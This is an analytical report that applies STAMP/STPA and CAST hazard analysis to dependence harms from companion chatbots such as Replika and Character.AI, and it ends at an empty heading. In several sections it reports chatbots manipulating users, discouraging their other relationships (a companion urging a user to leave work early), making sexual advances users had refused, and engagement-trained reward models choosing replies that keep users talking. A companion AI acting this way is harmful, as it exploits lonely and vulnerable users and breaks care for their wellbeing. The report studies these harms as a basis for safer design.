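# Companion chatbot dependence harms analysed as control failures: Replika and Character.AI

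## Companion chatbots and the control view of accidents

A companion chatbot is one designed for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship, rather than mainly for tasks such as writing code or looking things up. The user names it or picks a character, talks to it by text or voice, and returns the next day to continue the conversation. Two of the best-known services are Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, and Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022.

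Legislators have begun to treat such products as a category of their own. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, enacted in October 2025, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's earlier law also refers to whether a chatbot retains the user's history or starts conversations unprompted; California's does not, which makes it slightly broader. Because California's law covers systems "capable" of meeting social needs, not only those designed to do so, it might well include a general-purpose assistant that a lonely person confides in every night.

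### Two services and two incidents

A Replika user chooses a digital character's looks, hobbies and personality traits, then texts or calls it. The character can play a friend, a sibling, a mentor or a romantic partner. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, the character's mood depends on what the user says, how often they get in touch and how many gifts or coins they give it.

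The basic app is free, and the company earns money from a subscription called Replika Pro. According to Replika's help pages, subscribers get features including the relationship status "Romantic Partner", unblurred romantic selfies, and role-play during voice calls. In a reply to a reviewer on the App Store's *Replika* page, the developer said it had moved romantic role-play to the paid tier because it was part of a change in relationship status. Replika also gives users coins for reaching new levels and a reward for each day they open the app, with a secret gift on the seventh day, after which the count starts again. Users spend gems on clothes, room settings and personality traits. They mostly buy these gems with real money, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education platform.

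Character.AI works more like a library of characters. Users write a short description of a character (a figure from a television series, a historical person, a made-up therapist) and anyone can then chat with that character, so one user may have several relationships at once. Chatting is free, and the company has earned money from a monthly subscription and advertising. In 2024, Google also paid to license its technology.

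In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Users who had built romantic relationships with their chatbots described grief and said the companion they knew was gone. Luka restored the feature for existing users the following month.

The Character.AI incidents are suicides by teenagers after using the service. Their parents sued the company, beginning in October 2024 with the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. The parents' claims about what caused the deaths are allegations. Other chatbot lawsuits make similar claims. The law firm ZwillGen summarises the plaintiffs as alleging that chatbots facilitated suicide, fostered dependency or put engagement ahead of safety.

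Emotional dependence, which comes up in both stories, means reliance on the chatbot for emotional stability that persists although it harms the user or crowds out other support. It differs from attachment, which is only the bond, and from heavy use, which is only the amount of use. A widower who is fond of his Replika and would miss it is attached to it, but if he also sees his friends and sleeps well, he has little or no dependence. Someone may spend four hours a day on Character.AI writing a fantasy serial and stop easily when exams come. Someone else may chat for twenty minutes a night, be unable to get through a bad day without it, and have stopped phoning her sister. The company can measure the minutes from its server data, but it can't tell from that data that she has stopped phoning her sister.

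### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in the early 2000s. In STAMP, losses come from inadequate control of a whole system, and not only from the broken parts or individual mistakes that people usually look for when explaining an accident. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) counts interlocks and operating procedures as controls, along with regulation, insurance, workplace culture and the incentives an organisation sets.

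The unit of analysis is a control loop. A controller is a person, organisation or program that acts to keep a process within limits. What it does to the process is a control action, and the information that comes back is feedback. The controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the state of the process. A thermostat, for example, switches a heater on and off, reads the temperature, and treats its sensor reading as the temperature of the room. If it is hung above a radiator, that reading is too high and the room stays cold, even though the thermostat, the heater and the radiator all work.

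*STPA Introduction*, a set of workshop slides (Thomas, 2024), lists four conditions, taken from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, that any controller must meet. To keep control, an organisation needs all four: a suitable goal, the power to affect the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of how that state can change.

Thomas's worked example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The lander's legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, which was within its design limits, and sent a momentary signal to the computer, as required. The computer shut down the descent engines, as specified, and the craft fell and hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour. In the control loop, the controller was the thruster software, and its feedback was a touchdown signal that arrived while the craft was still in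 the air. The software's process model wrongly placed the craft on the ground, where switching off the engines would have been the right control action.

Leveson and Thomas add that the software was not supposed to be running at that point in the descent. The engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor, which was sensible in itself but exposed the software to the noise of the legs unfolding and so made the false belief possible.

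The official record is more complicated than the slides. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) gives the false landing signal only as "the most probable cause", because the lander sent no data during its descent and nobody can confirm that it reached the engine phase. The review team also found that no software requirement called for clearing false signals before using the sensors. A system test might have exposed the gap, but a design error had left the touchdown sensors wrongly wired for it, and nobody repeated the test with the right wiring. Thomas's line that no single component failed is therefore fair for the flight, if the likeliest account is right, though people had made an ordinary mistake on the ground.

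### How a working chatbot gets past a failure analysis

Older hazard analysis methods are designed to find failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system and consider how each might fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the failures that could combine to cause it. Leveson and Thomas argue that these methods depend on taking a system apart, which is valid only if the parts behave the same alone as together and no feedback loops connect them. One of their counterexamples involves Washington state's car ferries. A rental firm had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices worked as designed, but they disabled the cars on board when the ferries moved, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

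Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot that she would rather talk to it than go to a friend's birthday party. The language model writes a warm reply, in character. The memory feature brings up something she mentioned last week, the next evening's notification arrives on time, and her subscription renews. An analyst using an FMEA worksheet would find every component within specification. But after six months of such evenings, she may have few friends left to invite her, which would make the chatbot even more attractive.

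Failure-based methods fit this case poorly for two reasons. First, the harm is a loop made of intended behaviour. Thomas notes that chain-of-failure models treat events as deviations from intended behaviour and run causes in one direction, so they leave out loops. Second, the harm does not start at any particular moment. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set fault trees aside for AI partly because the method assumes an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual process may not have. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, make the more general point that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards.

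An FMEA team could add a row that reads "chatbot encourages withdrawal from friends", but somebody would first have to decide that the warm reply was a failure, even though it met the specification. FMEA doesn't help with that decision. Some chatbot harms are component failures, such as a crisis filter that crashes. Leveson and Thomas treat the failure-chain model as a subset of STAMP, so the control view also covers those cases.

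### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas build on STAMP. Analysts can start it before a system exists, with as little as one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

The first step defines the purpose of the analysis. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death or lasting psychological harm. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Hazards are limited to what the designers can influence. In the handbook's example, a nuclear plant's operators can't control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. A companion chatbot's designers likewise can't control whether a user is bereaved, so bereavement is one of the surrounding conditions.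 Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must satisfy to prevent the hazard.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows all the loops arranged by authority, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. Leveson and Thomas say that the drawing alone sometimes exposes the flaw. It may show a controller that acts without the feedback it needs, or feedback that goes to people with no power to act on it. An arrow on the diagram does not guarantee that a control action is followed or that feedback is sent.

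The third step is to identify how each control action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways and say the list is provably complete. The table shows their example of an aircraft's automatic brake alongside an invented example of a chatbot that shows a crisis message and suspends role-play.

| How the action is unsafe | Automatic brake (Leveson and Thomas) | Crisis message and pause in role-play (illustration) |
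|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No braking during the landing roll | No message when a user says they want to die |
| The controller gives it | Braking during a normal take-off | The message ends the chat while a distressed user is alone and still talking |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | The message appears the morning after the user's disclosure |
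| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Role-play resumes after one reply, while the user is still in distress |

Each filled cell describes an unsafe control action (UCA), a control action that leads to a hazard in a given context. Braking, for example, is unsafe only in some contexts, and engineers would not build in an action that was always unsafe. A full UCA also names the controller and links to the hazard, and its context describes the actual conditions rather than what the controller believes. An analyst must keep a UCA even when a safeguard exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work.

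*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software built on machine learning, instead classifies unsafe actions as absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or cut short. These six categories cover the same range of problems.

The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, the causes that could lead to a UCA or a hazard. Sometimes the controller gives the right command but it isn't carried out. More often, the analyst asks why a controller would choose wrongly. It may break down, follow a bad decision rule, receive a bad command from a controller above it, or have a false process model. The process model may be false because feedback is wrong, arrives late or never arrives, because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, or because nobody designed any feedback.

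Leveson and Thomas give an example of that last kind from the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator. The pedals were the same parts as in the real aircraft, but the simulator's software left out the small dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. The pilots felt no dip and kept pressing, which stronger pedals would not have changed.

### Working backwards with CAST

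Analysts use STPA to anticipate how a design could lead to accidents. After an accident, they can use its sister method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), to work out which controls were inadequate and why the people involved acted as they did. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) places STAMP and CAST among four systems methods that accident researchers have used widely since the turn of the century.

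A study of Replika and Character.AI needs both CAST and STPA. The losses, or alleged losses, have already occurred, so analysts can use CAST to examine the record of who did what and who knew what. They can use STPA to examine whether anyone could have foreseen the losses. Because an analyst who knows the outcome can always find an unsafe control action (UCA) that fits it, a fair test includes only UCAs that a team could have derived before launch from the design and an ordinary list of losses.

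There appears to be no published STPA of either incident. The losses, hazards, unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and tables that follow are therefore original to this report, though based on sourced facts. Other analysts might construct them differently. Carlucci and colleagues likewise describe their own work as one defensible application of each method, not the only possible result.

### STPA for AI systems

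STPA was developed around aircraft and power plants, where people mostly agree on what counts as unsafe. The closest thing to a manual for AI is a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), presented in *From Silos to Systems*. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) developed it by running STPA on three systems and noting where the method needed adjusting. The first was a Dutch linear regression model that warns doctors of late-onset sepsis in premature infants. The second was a Canadian project in which a reinforcement learning program (one that learns by trial and reward) sets insulin doses with no human in the loop. The third was text-to-image generation for artists' storyboards, for which Rismani interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with fifteen.

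None of the three cases involved a chatbot, so applying PHASE to a companion service is an extrapolation, but several of its changes carry over well. The first step widens the list of losses beyond death and injury. The insulin case, for example, includes loss of quality of life, meaning comfort and autonomy. The second step lets a component change roles. The sepsis alert informs a doctor, who may ignore it, but if the hospital makes its use mandatory, the alert in effect controls the doctor. A companion chatbot looks similar because it takes instructions from its user but may also come to influence what the user does.

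The four types of UCA needed little change, though Rismani and colleagues found that whether an action is unsafe often depends more on social context than on technical timing. At the fourth step they added a class of loss scenario they consider specific to AI, in which existing safeguards become inadequate after retraining, a new kind of use or an update, as with the update that caused trouble for Replika's users.

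Other researchers have applied STPA elsewhere in AI. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies start by having one or two people try the method on one narrow threat, and estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn it in a few weeks. Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to analyse a coding agent inside a generic AI laboratory. Working from published safety frameworks and law, they found four control actions that no one was named to carry out, including the authority to pause or restrict a deployment. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis, and identifies hazards such as the tool releasing a report with unresolved validation errors.

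The nearest precedent for applying STPA to psychological harm concerns driverless cars. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) adapts all four steps to people's interactions with autonomous vehicles, on the grounds that no defined method existed for analysing psychological hazards in systems. A later version, *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), adds a risk rating for each loss scenario. Both keep STPA's method but change what counts as a loss, so they give engineers at least a template for tracing distress to a control action.

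The harder problem is that STPA captures social influence between agents poorly, because it describes every interaction as control or feedback. Rismani and colleagues list this among the method's known limits. It matters little for a sepsis alert, but social influence is the product a companion chatbot provides. Treating an affectionate message as a "control action" helps identify who wrote the system behind it and what they could have changed, but explains almost nothing about why the message mattered so much to the person reading it. Explaining that requires research on the users themselves.

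## Losses, hazards and who controls what in a companion service

The first step of STPA begins with people. Leveson and Thomas have analysts list everyone with a stake in the system, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. Users of a companion service value their health, and they also value the companion. Parents care about a child's safety, sleep and schooling, and the company cares about revenue. The analysis here keeps four losses, all of which fall on users:

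- L-1: death or injury by self-harm
- L-2: lasting psychological harm
- L-3: loss of relationships, schooling, work or sleep
- L-4: loss of companionship that the user values

L-3 is separate from L-2 because a student can fail a year, or lose touch with all her friends, without developing a diagnosable psychiatric disorder. L-4 is on the list because companionship is the mission of a companion service, and Leveson and Thomas include "loss of mission" alongside loss of life in their sample list. Without L-4, a service that nobody could use would count as the safest. There is some evidence that AI companionship does people good. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly about risks, cites a study in which AI companions relieved loneliness about as much as talking with another person did.

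Analysts should also record what they exclude. These four losses exclude privacy, the company's finances and harm to third parties, although Knox and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that a companion hinted to a user that he should kill his parents.

### From losses to hazards

A hazard must be a state of the whole system that its designers never want it to enter. Leveson and Thomas give "aircraft in flight" as an example of a state that isn't a hazard, because aircraft are meant to fly, even though they can crash while flying. Similarly, "the user is attached to the companion" can't be a hazard, because a companion service has little purpose if its users never grow attached. H-1 therefore has to describe something narrower.

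| Hazard | Possible losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: Reliance on the companion grows while the user's other support shrinks, and nothing limits it | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-1: The service must limit growing reliance when a user's other support is shrinking |
| H-2: A user in suicidal crisis stays in a conversation that does not connect them to help | L-1, L-2 | SC-2: A conversation with a user in suicidal crisis must connect them to help |
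| H-3: A dependent user abruptly loses the companion or its character | L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4 | SC-3: A dependent user must not lose the companion or its character abruptly |
| H-4: A minor is in sexual or romantic role-play | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-4: The service must keep minors out of sexual and romantic role-play |

H-1 applies only when all three of its conditions are met. Someone who moves to a new city and talks to a companion every night for a month, while slowly getting to know her colleagues, meets only the first. H-4 counts as a hazard because hazards are defined under the worst surrounding conditions, which here might mean a fifteen-year-old who is depressed, has stopped seeing friends and takes the romance to be real. It is the easiest hazard to dispute, since romance is an ordinary subject for teenage fiction and another fifteen-year-old may write a love story with a chatbot and come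 to no harm.

The constraints specify what must hold, not how to achieve it. SC-2 omits a helpline number because a user can dismiss the number and keep talking, which leaves the hazard in place. Leveson and Thomas also describe a second kind of constraint, for when a hazard occurs anyway. For H-3, it would require the service to detect when a dependent user has abruptly lost the companion and to reduce the harm.

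H-3 does not cover every case of L-4. A widower who enjoys his Replika without depending on it would suffer L-4 if it vanished, but H-3 covers only dependent users. Widening H-3 to everyone who would miss something would make many product updates hazards. The narrow wording prioritises the people in most danger but allows some others to lose something they valued.

### Checking the hazards against two accounts of harm

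For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) downloaded six years of posts from Replika's main Reddit community, up to 14 March 2023, and extracted the text from screenshots of conversations that users had shared. They collected 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, and two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand. Their first codebook, adapted from existing lists of AI harms, mostly listed outcomes such as financial loss and had no categories for manipulation or infidelity, so they rewrote it to classify the chatbot's behaviour.

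GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then coded the rest. Its agreement with the human coders was acceptable (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though it may have flagged too much as harmful. The researchers found harmful behaviour in 23% of their own sample, and the figure for the whole set was 29%.

| Category in Zhang and colleagues | Share of harmful excerpts | Hazard it bears on |
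|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | H-4, where the user is a minor |
| Relational transgression (disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity) | 25.9% | H-1 |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | Mostly none |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | None |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | H-2 |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | None (excluded loss) |

The shares are weak evidence of how often any of this happens in ordinary use, because people post the exchanges that struck them, but they are more useful for showing what kinds of thing happen. In one exchange, a small instance of H-1, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika told them to, so that they could spend more time with it. Zhang and colleagues also sort the chatbot's behaviour into four roles, according to who started the harmful exchange and how directly the chatbot took part. A perpetrator starts and carries out the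 harm, and an instigator starts it by encouraging the user. A facilitator joins in something the user began. An enabler endorses what the user began or merely fails to intervene, which is close to H-2 and to the STPA category of a control action that the controller doesn't give.

The taxonomy covers only what a chatbot says, so it leaves out H-3, which involves a feature disappearing. The excerpts are also only a few exchanges long, too short to show H-1, which takes months and may consist entirely of kind messages.

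The comparison also reveals a gap in the STPA. Sexual misconduct was the most common form of harassment, at 16.3% of all harmful excerpts, and much of it consisted of advances that users had refused. The category includes conversations with minors but doesn't count them separately. An adult who keeps receiving such advances could suffer L-2, and none of the four hazards covers that. A full STPA of a companion service would need a fifth hazard, perhaps "the companion continues conduct that the user has refused". This analysis omits it because the subject is dependence, and a user can receive such advances on the first evening, before becoming dependent.

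Knox and colleagues collected harmful traits of AI companions from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction. Their group, which included computer scientists, literary scholars and a lawyer, kept the traits it found plausible. For each trait, they drew a graph linking causes, such as commercial incentives, to the trait, and the trait to harms, such as reduced autonomy. They call these links speculative and offer them as hypotheses for others to test.

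The paper analyses four traits at length and fourteen briefly. Two of the four match H-1 and H-3 closely. "Absence of natural endpoints" means a chatbot has no life events, such as death or a move abroad, that would end the relationship. "Vulnerability to product sunsetting" means a company can end it at any time. A third, "high attachment anxiety", describes a needy or jealous companion that discourages the user from seeing other people, which is the shrinking support in H-1. No trait deals specifically with H-2 or H-4, though the paper suggests disabling romance and sexual role-play for minors.

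The method's graphs contain no loops, a simplification that Knox and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore cannot represent the loop in H-1, in which reliance weakens a user's friendships and weaker friendships increase reliance.

Together, the two accounts cover all four hazards, which is mildly reassuring. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had compiled their list without knowing about Replika's feature removal and the Florida teenager's death. But both papers discuss Replika and Character.AI, and the four hazards above also come from an analysis that began with those services.

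### Continuing can do harm, and so can stopping

SC-1 and SC-3 conflict. A company that notices a user becoming reliant on a character could cap the user's hours, make the character less affectionate or close the account. Each measure removes something the user relies on, and imposing it overnight moves the user from H-1 to H-3.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes that altered or ended people's relationships with AI companions, on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Half were made for safety or regulatory reasons, a category that includes app-store rules and copyright claims. For 19 of the changes, the researchers compared Reddit posts from 90 days before to 14 days after. They used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to filter out general shifts in mood. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose when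 the changes began, as did the emotional intensity of grief-related language.

The classifiers score words and can't diagnose anyone. Apart from shutdowns and losses of access, Do and colleagues also included only changes that had already drawn documented complaints, so their average probably overstates the effect of a typical update. The rise in suicidal language still matters because it bears on whether H-3 can lead to L-1 as well as L-4. STPA lets analysts rank losses, so if H-3 led only to L-4, they could put preventing deaths first and accept some disappointment, but ranking doesn't resolve the conflict if H-3 can also lead to L-1.

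The word "abruptly" offers a better way to reconcile SC-1 and SC-3. A company can meet SC-1 with a gradual limit, and SC-3 prohibits only abrupt changes, so the company doesn't have to run a companion for ever. Do and colleagues found worse immediate reactions, on several measures, when the change removed something the relationship depended on and when the company gave no practical help with the transition. In 22 of the 30 cases, companies offered no such help, which could include exporting old conversations, continued access to an earlier model or a farewell session. The paper also cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among the more attached.

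Withdrawing a companion gradually, with no stated end, might be worse for users than a clear stop. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts on the end of relationships with AI companions. Users who thought the change was reversible often got stuck trying to repair the companion, while those who saw it as final tended to look back and move on. The paper also reports more closure among users who ended the relationship themselves, although its summary of common patterns describes many of these users as trying to get the companion back.

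There is no good case for tapering with H-4. A company that finds a child in sexual role-play has to stop it at once, even if the child is dependent, and then deal with H-3 as best it can. Character.AI did phase in its wider restriction on minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, and report that several users described it as "absolute hell".

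A company's appeal to H-3 also warrants suspicion. Keeping the companion running guards against L-4 but also preserves the subscription, so a company could use "withdrawal would hurt them" as an excuse for never limiting any user. One safeguard is to settle the terms before anyone is dependent. Knox and colleagues recommend that on the day companies launch a product, they publish a plan for closing it. They also suggest designing companions with an ending, and point to a version of the Tamagotchi virtual pet that could grow up, find a partner and leave.

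### Who can act, and on what information

The second step of STPA is to model the control structure. The table below does this for a generic service. Its last column gives the belief that each controller's usual feedback would tend to support. These beliefs are not findings about any particular company, parent or doctor.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback received | What the controller believes |
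|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Makes rules, investigates, orders changes, imposes fines | Complaints, press reports, lawsuits, company filings | The company knows who its users are and can carry out an order safely |
| App store | Lists or removes the app, sets its age rating | The developer's description, reviews, complaints | The app matches its description and rating |
| Company leadership | Sets targets, budgets and the minimum age; approves launches and removals | Revenue, subscriptions, engagement metrics, legal advice | People use the service a lot because it is good for them |
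| Training and product teams | Train and update the model; design memory, notifications, filters and crisis messages | Test results, user ratings, trials of new features, bug reports | A reply that users rate highly is a good reply |
| The model | Replies, plays roles, recalls past details, offers crisis information | The user's messages and stored history | The conversation gives a true picture of the user |
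| Parents | Set rules for devices, talk to the child, seek care | Mood, sleep, school reports, screen-time totals | The child is playing a game or chatting with friends |
| Clinicians | Ask questions, diagnose, treat, agree a safety plan | What the patient and family say at appointments | The patient has mentioned everyone who matters to them |
| The user | Chooses and steers the character, pays, leaves; seeks out or avoids other people | The companion's replies, notifications, their own mood, friends' reactions | The companion cares and will be there tomorrow |

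The table includes a row for the model because a program can be a controller. Its "belief" is only how its inputs represent the user, and reward training affects how it responds to those inputs.

The controls in the table form two branches that meet only at the user. One runs from the regulator and the app store through the company to the model, and the other starts with parents and clinicians. A father who tells his daughter to put the phone away at ten has no way to pass that limit to the model, which may send her a message at a quarter past. Leveson and Thomas list this as a flaw that a control structure can expose, in which two controllers give conflicting commands to the same process and neither can detect the conflict.

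The controllers at the top have strong but blunt actions. An app store can rate an app or remove it, but can do little in between. Knox and colleagues note that when xAI added a flirtatious, sexually explicit companion to its Grok app in 2025, Apple's store reportedly still rated the app as suitable for twelve-year-olds. Do and colleagues describe the removal of SpicyChat, a companion service, from the same store. The app later stopped working even for people who had installed it, and they had to move to the website.

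Several cells in the third column omit information the controller would need. The regulator's row, for example, doesn't include the number of dependent users, so a regulator can order a change without knowing whom it will hurt.

### The user as controller and controlled process

It isn't unusual in STPA for something to be both controller and controlled. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, an aircraft's automation takes commands from the crew and gives commands to the systems beneath it. Those commands all run down a chain, but a user and a companion influence each other. Within a single conversation, the user is in charge. She picks the character, sets the scene and closes the app when she likes. Over several months, the companion's replies may affect how often she opens the app, what she asks of it and whether she calls anyone else.

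Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who had been role-playing as a prince protected by a female knight. He realised that he was spending more and more time in that world and thinking about it constantly, so he uninstalled the app, and felt empty afterwards. In control terms, the process was his own reliance, and he noticed its state, judged it correctly and acted.

Ashby's four conditions for control are a goal, power, feedback and a model. Dependence on a companion chatbot can undermine each one. For example, a user's best evidence about her loneliness is how she feels, and she may feel better each night because she has just been talking to the companion. Her feelings would then be a poor guide to how lonely she is, just as a thermostat hung above a radiator is a poor guide to the temperature of the room.

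The user's model of the service may also be wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that many users think of the companion as separate from the company and software that produce it, and some described updates as the company attacking their companion. Such a user is likely to see a safety measure as an attack and try to get round it. Users can act by deleting the app, but Knox and colleagues cite reports of guilt and shame among Replika users at the idea of "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle.

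As for the goal, the same paper distinguishes what someone wants now from what they want to want, as with a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. A service that responds only to what the user wants now gives them plenty of control over the next ten minutes but perhaps less over the next year.

The control diagram should show the user as both a controller and a controlled process, so that the analyst can at least ask whether any design change leaves her better able to control her own reliance on the chatbot. An analyst who treats her only as a controller will conclude that she chose to rely on it and could stop, while treating her only as a process will lead to a company managing adults for their own good, based on guesses about their private lives.

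### Where the system ends, and who decides what counts as a loss

The four hazards cover only what a company can influence, which is where Leveson and Thomas would draw the boundary for a company's own analysis. The control table also includes parents, clinicians, app stores and regulators, because a legislature deciding what to require of companies can influence more than a product team can.

Even the wider boundary leaves out some people who can end a companion. Some services run on another company's model, and Janitor AI lost access to one because of the supplier's terms, according to Do and colleagues. Insolvency is another route to H-3. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, after which a court had to approve how the company could be sold (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform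 with a bid of over $32 million and would keep it running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The table has no row for a bankruptcy judge, a creditor or a bidder, who deal mostly with debts and assets.

A company can't guarantee that it will never run out of money, so insolvency counts as a surrounding condition, like the wind around a nuclear plant, but the company can plan for it. Embodied, which made Moxie, a companion robot for children, shut down after a funding round collapsed, but it gave notice and released OpenMoxie, a version meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company.

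The sale also shows how much the analysis depends on who draws up the list of losses. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale over the privacy of children's conversations. They say that 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts involved belong to minors. A sale that kept every companion running and handed over every chat log would not count as a loss under L-1 to L-4.

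STPA has no rule for settling which outcomes count as losses. Leveson and Thomas say that management, government or customers may define them. That works well enough for aircraft, but Rismani and colleagues point out that with AI there is often no agreement on which outcomes are acceptable. A teenager and her mother may disagree about whether losing the companion is the worst outcome on the list or the solution. An adult who has replaced a dull circle of friends with a chatbot may deny, perhaps correctly, that L-3 has happened to him.

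Knox and colleagues offer a test for harm that compares outcomes instead of relying on anyone's word. A companion harms someone if they are worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The first comparison is hard to meet because it requires good evidence of how the person would have fared without the companion. The second is rather easy to meet, since almost any product could have been designed better. This definition of harm is probably too broad, but it suits a hazard analysis, whose purpose is to find the better design.

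In practice, courts help decide which losses get a company's attention. Knox and colleagues explain that American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is built mainly around physical harm. For purely emotional harm, a plaintiff has to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk and behaved in a way no civilised community would tolerate. Executives who learned about losses only from their lawyers would therefore hear a good deal about L-1, much less about L-2, and almost nothing about the harm to a lonely man whose companion changed overnight.

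## How optimising for engagement changes what the chatbot does

Executives can see every day how much people use the service, but they may hear about harm only through their lawyers. The company's side of the control loop uses this usage data as feedback. Its servers log whether a user answers a reply, asks for a different one, presses thumbs-up or comes back the next day. Engineers turn the logs into a score, which they use to train the model or to choose among its replies. They then run an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one, to check whether use rises.

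The score usually comes from a second, often smaller model called a reward model. Engineers train it on many past replies, each labelled with what the user did next, to predict the label for new replies. If the label is "the user wrote again", the reward model estimates how likely this user is to write again at this point in the conversation.

Engineers can use that estimate in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In best-of-N selection, they leave the chatbot unchanged, have it draft several replies, and show the user only the highest-scoring one. Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed, and the chatbot drafts four replies. The reward model might estimate a 20% chance that she will respond to "Sleep well" and a 70% chance, the highest of the four, that she will respond to "Wait, I wanted to ask you something".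 She is then shown the reply that asks her to wait, although nobody at the company decided to keep her up.

### XiaoIce and Chai

Microsoft released XiaoIce, a social chatbot with the persona of a young woman, in China in 2014. Zhou, Li and Gao (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, say they optimised it for long-term engagement, measured as the expected number of conversation turns per session. The average reached 23. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) records one session of 7,151 turns, which lasted more than 29 hours, and presents such long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives. A conversation that long might also be a reason to check on the person, but a target of turns per session has no upper limit, so the session could only count as a success.

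Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters, published a much more detailed account of its loop in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversational data made it bland. They then trained reward models on records of Chai users' conversations. One label marked the last reply or two before a user left as unengaging and all earlier replies as engaging. Another recorded whether the user had pressed a button to get a different reply. In the live system, the chatbot usually drafted four replies and the reward model picked one.

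Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned users to the plain chatbot or to the same chatbot with a reward model, and compared conversation length over at least twelve hours. They then tested the best versions on groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days to measure retention, the share of users who come back. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by just over 30%. These are relative gains, so a service that used to keep ten users in a hundred for a month would now keep about thirteen.

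One trial compared different labels over the same thirty days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. Perhaps a reply can prolong a conversation without making the user want to return for another. Whatever the reason, "engagement" covers several targets that don't always improve together, and a company chooses among them.

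Irvine and colleagues also tried training on users' star ratings, which lengthened conversations by less than 10%. Users had given the top rating to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings contained little information. These results give a company a commercial reason to train on users' behaviour and give less weight to their stated preferences.

The paper is rough (an X stands in for a missing number in several places), but its main finding, that selecting replies for engagement increases use, is credible because the study used random assignment. It reports much less about how the replies changed. Its four metrics (conversation length, requests for another reply, star ratings and retention) don't distinguish users who are enjoying themselves from users who are finding it hard to leave.

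### Practice in 2025 and 2026

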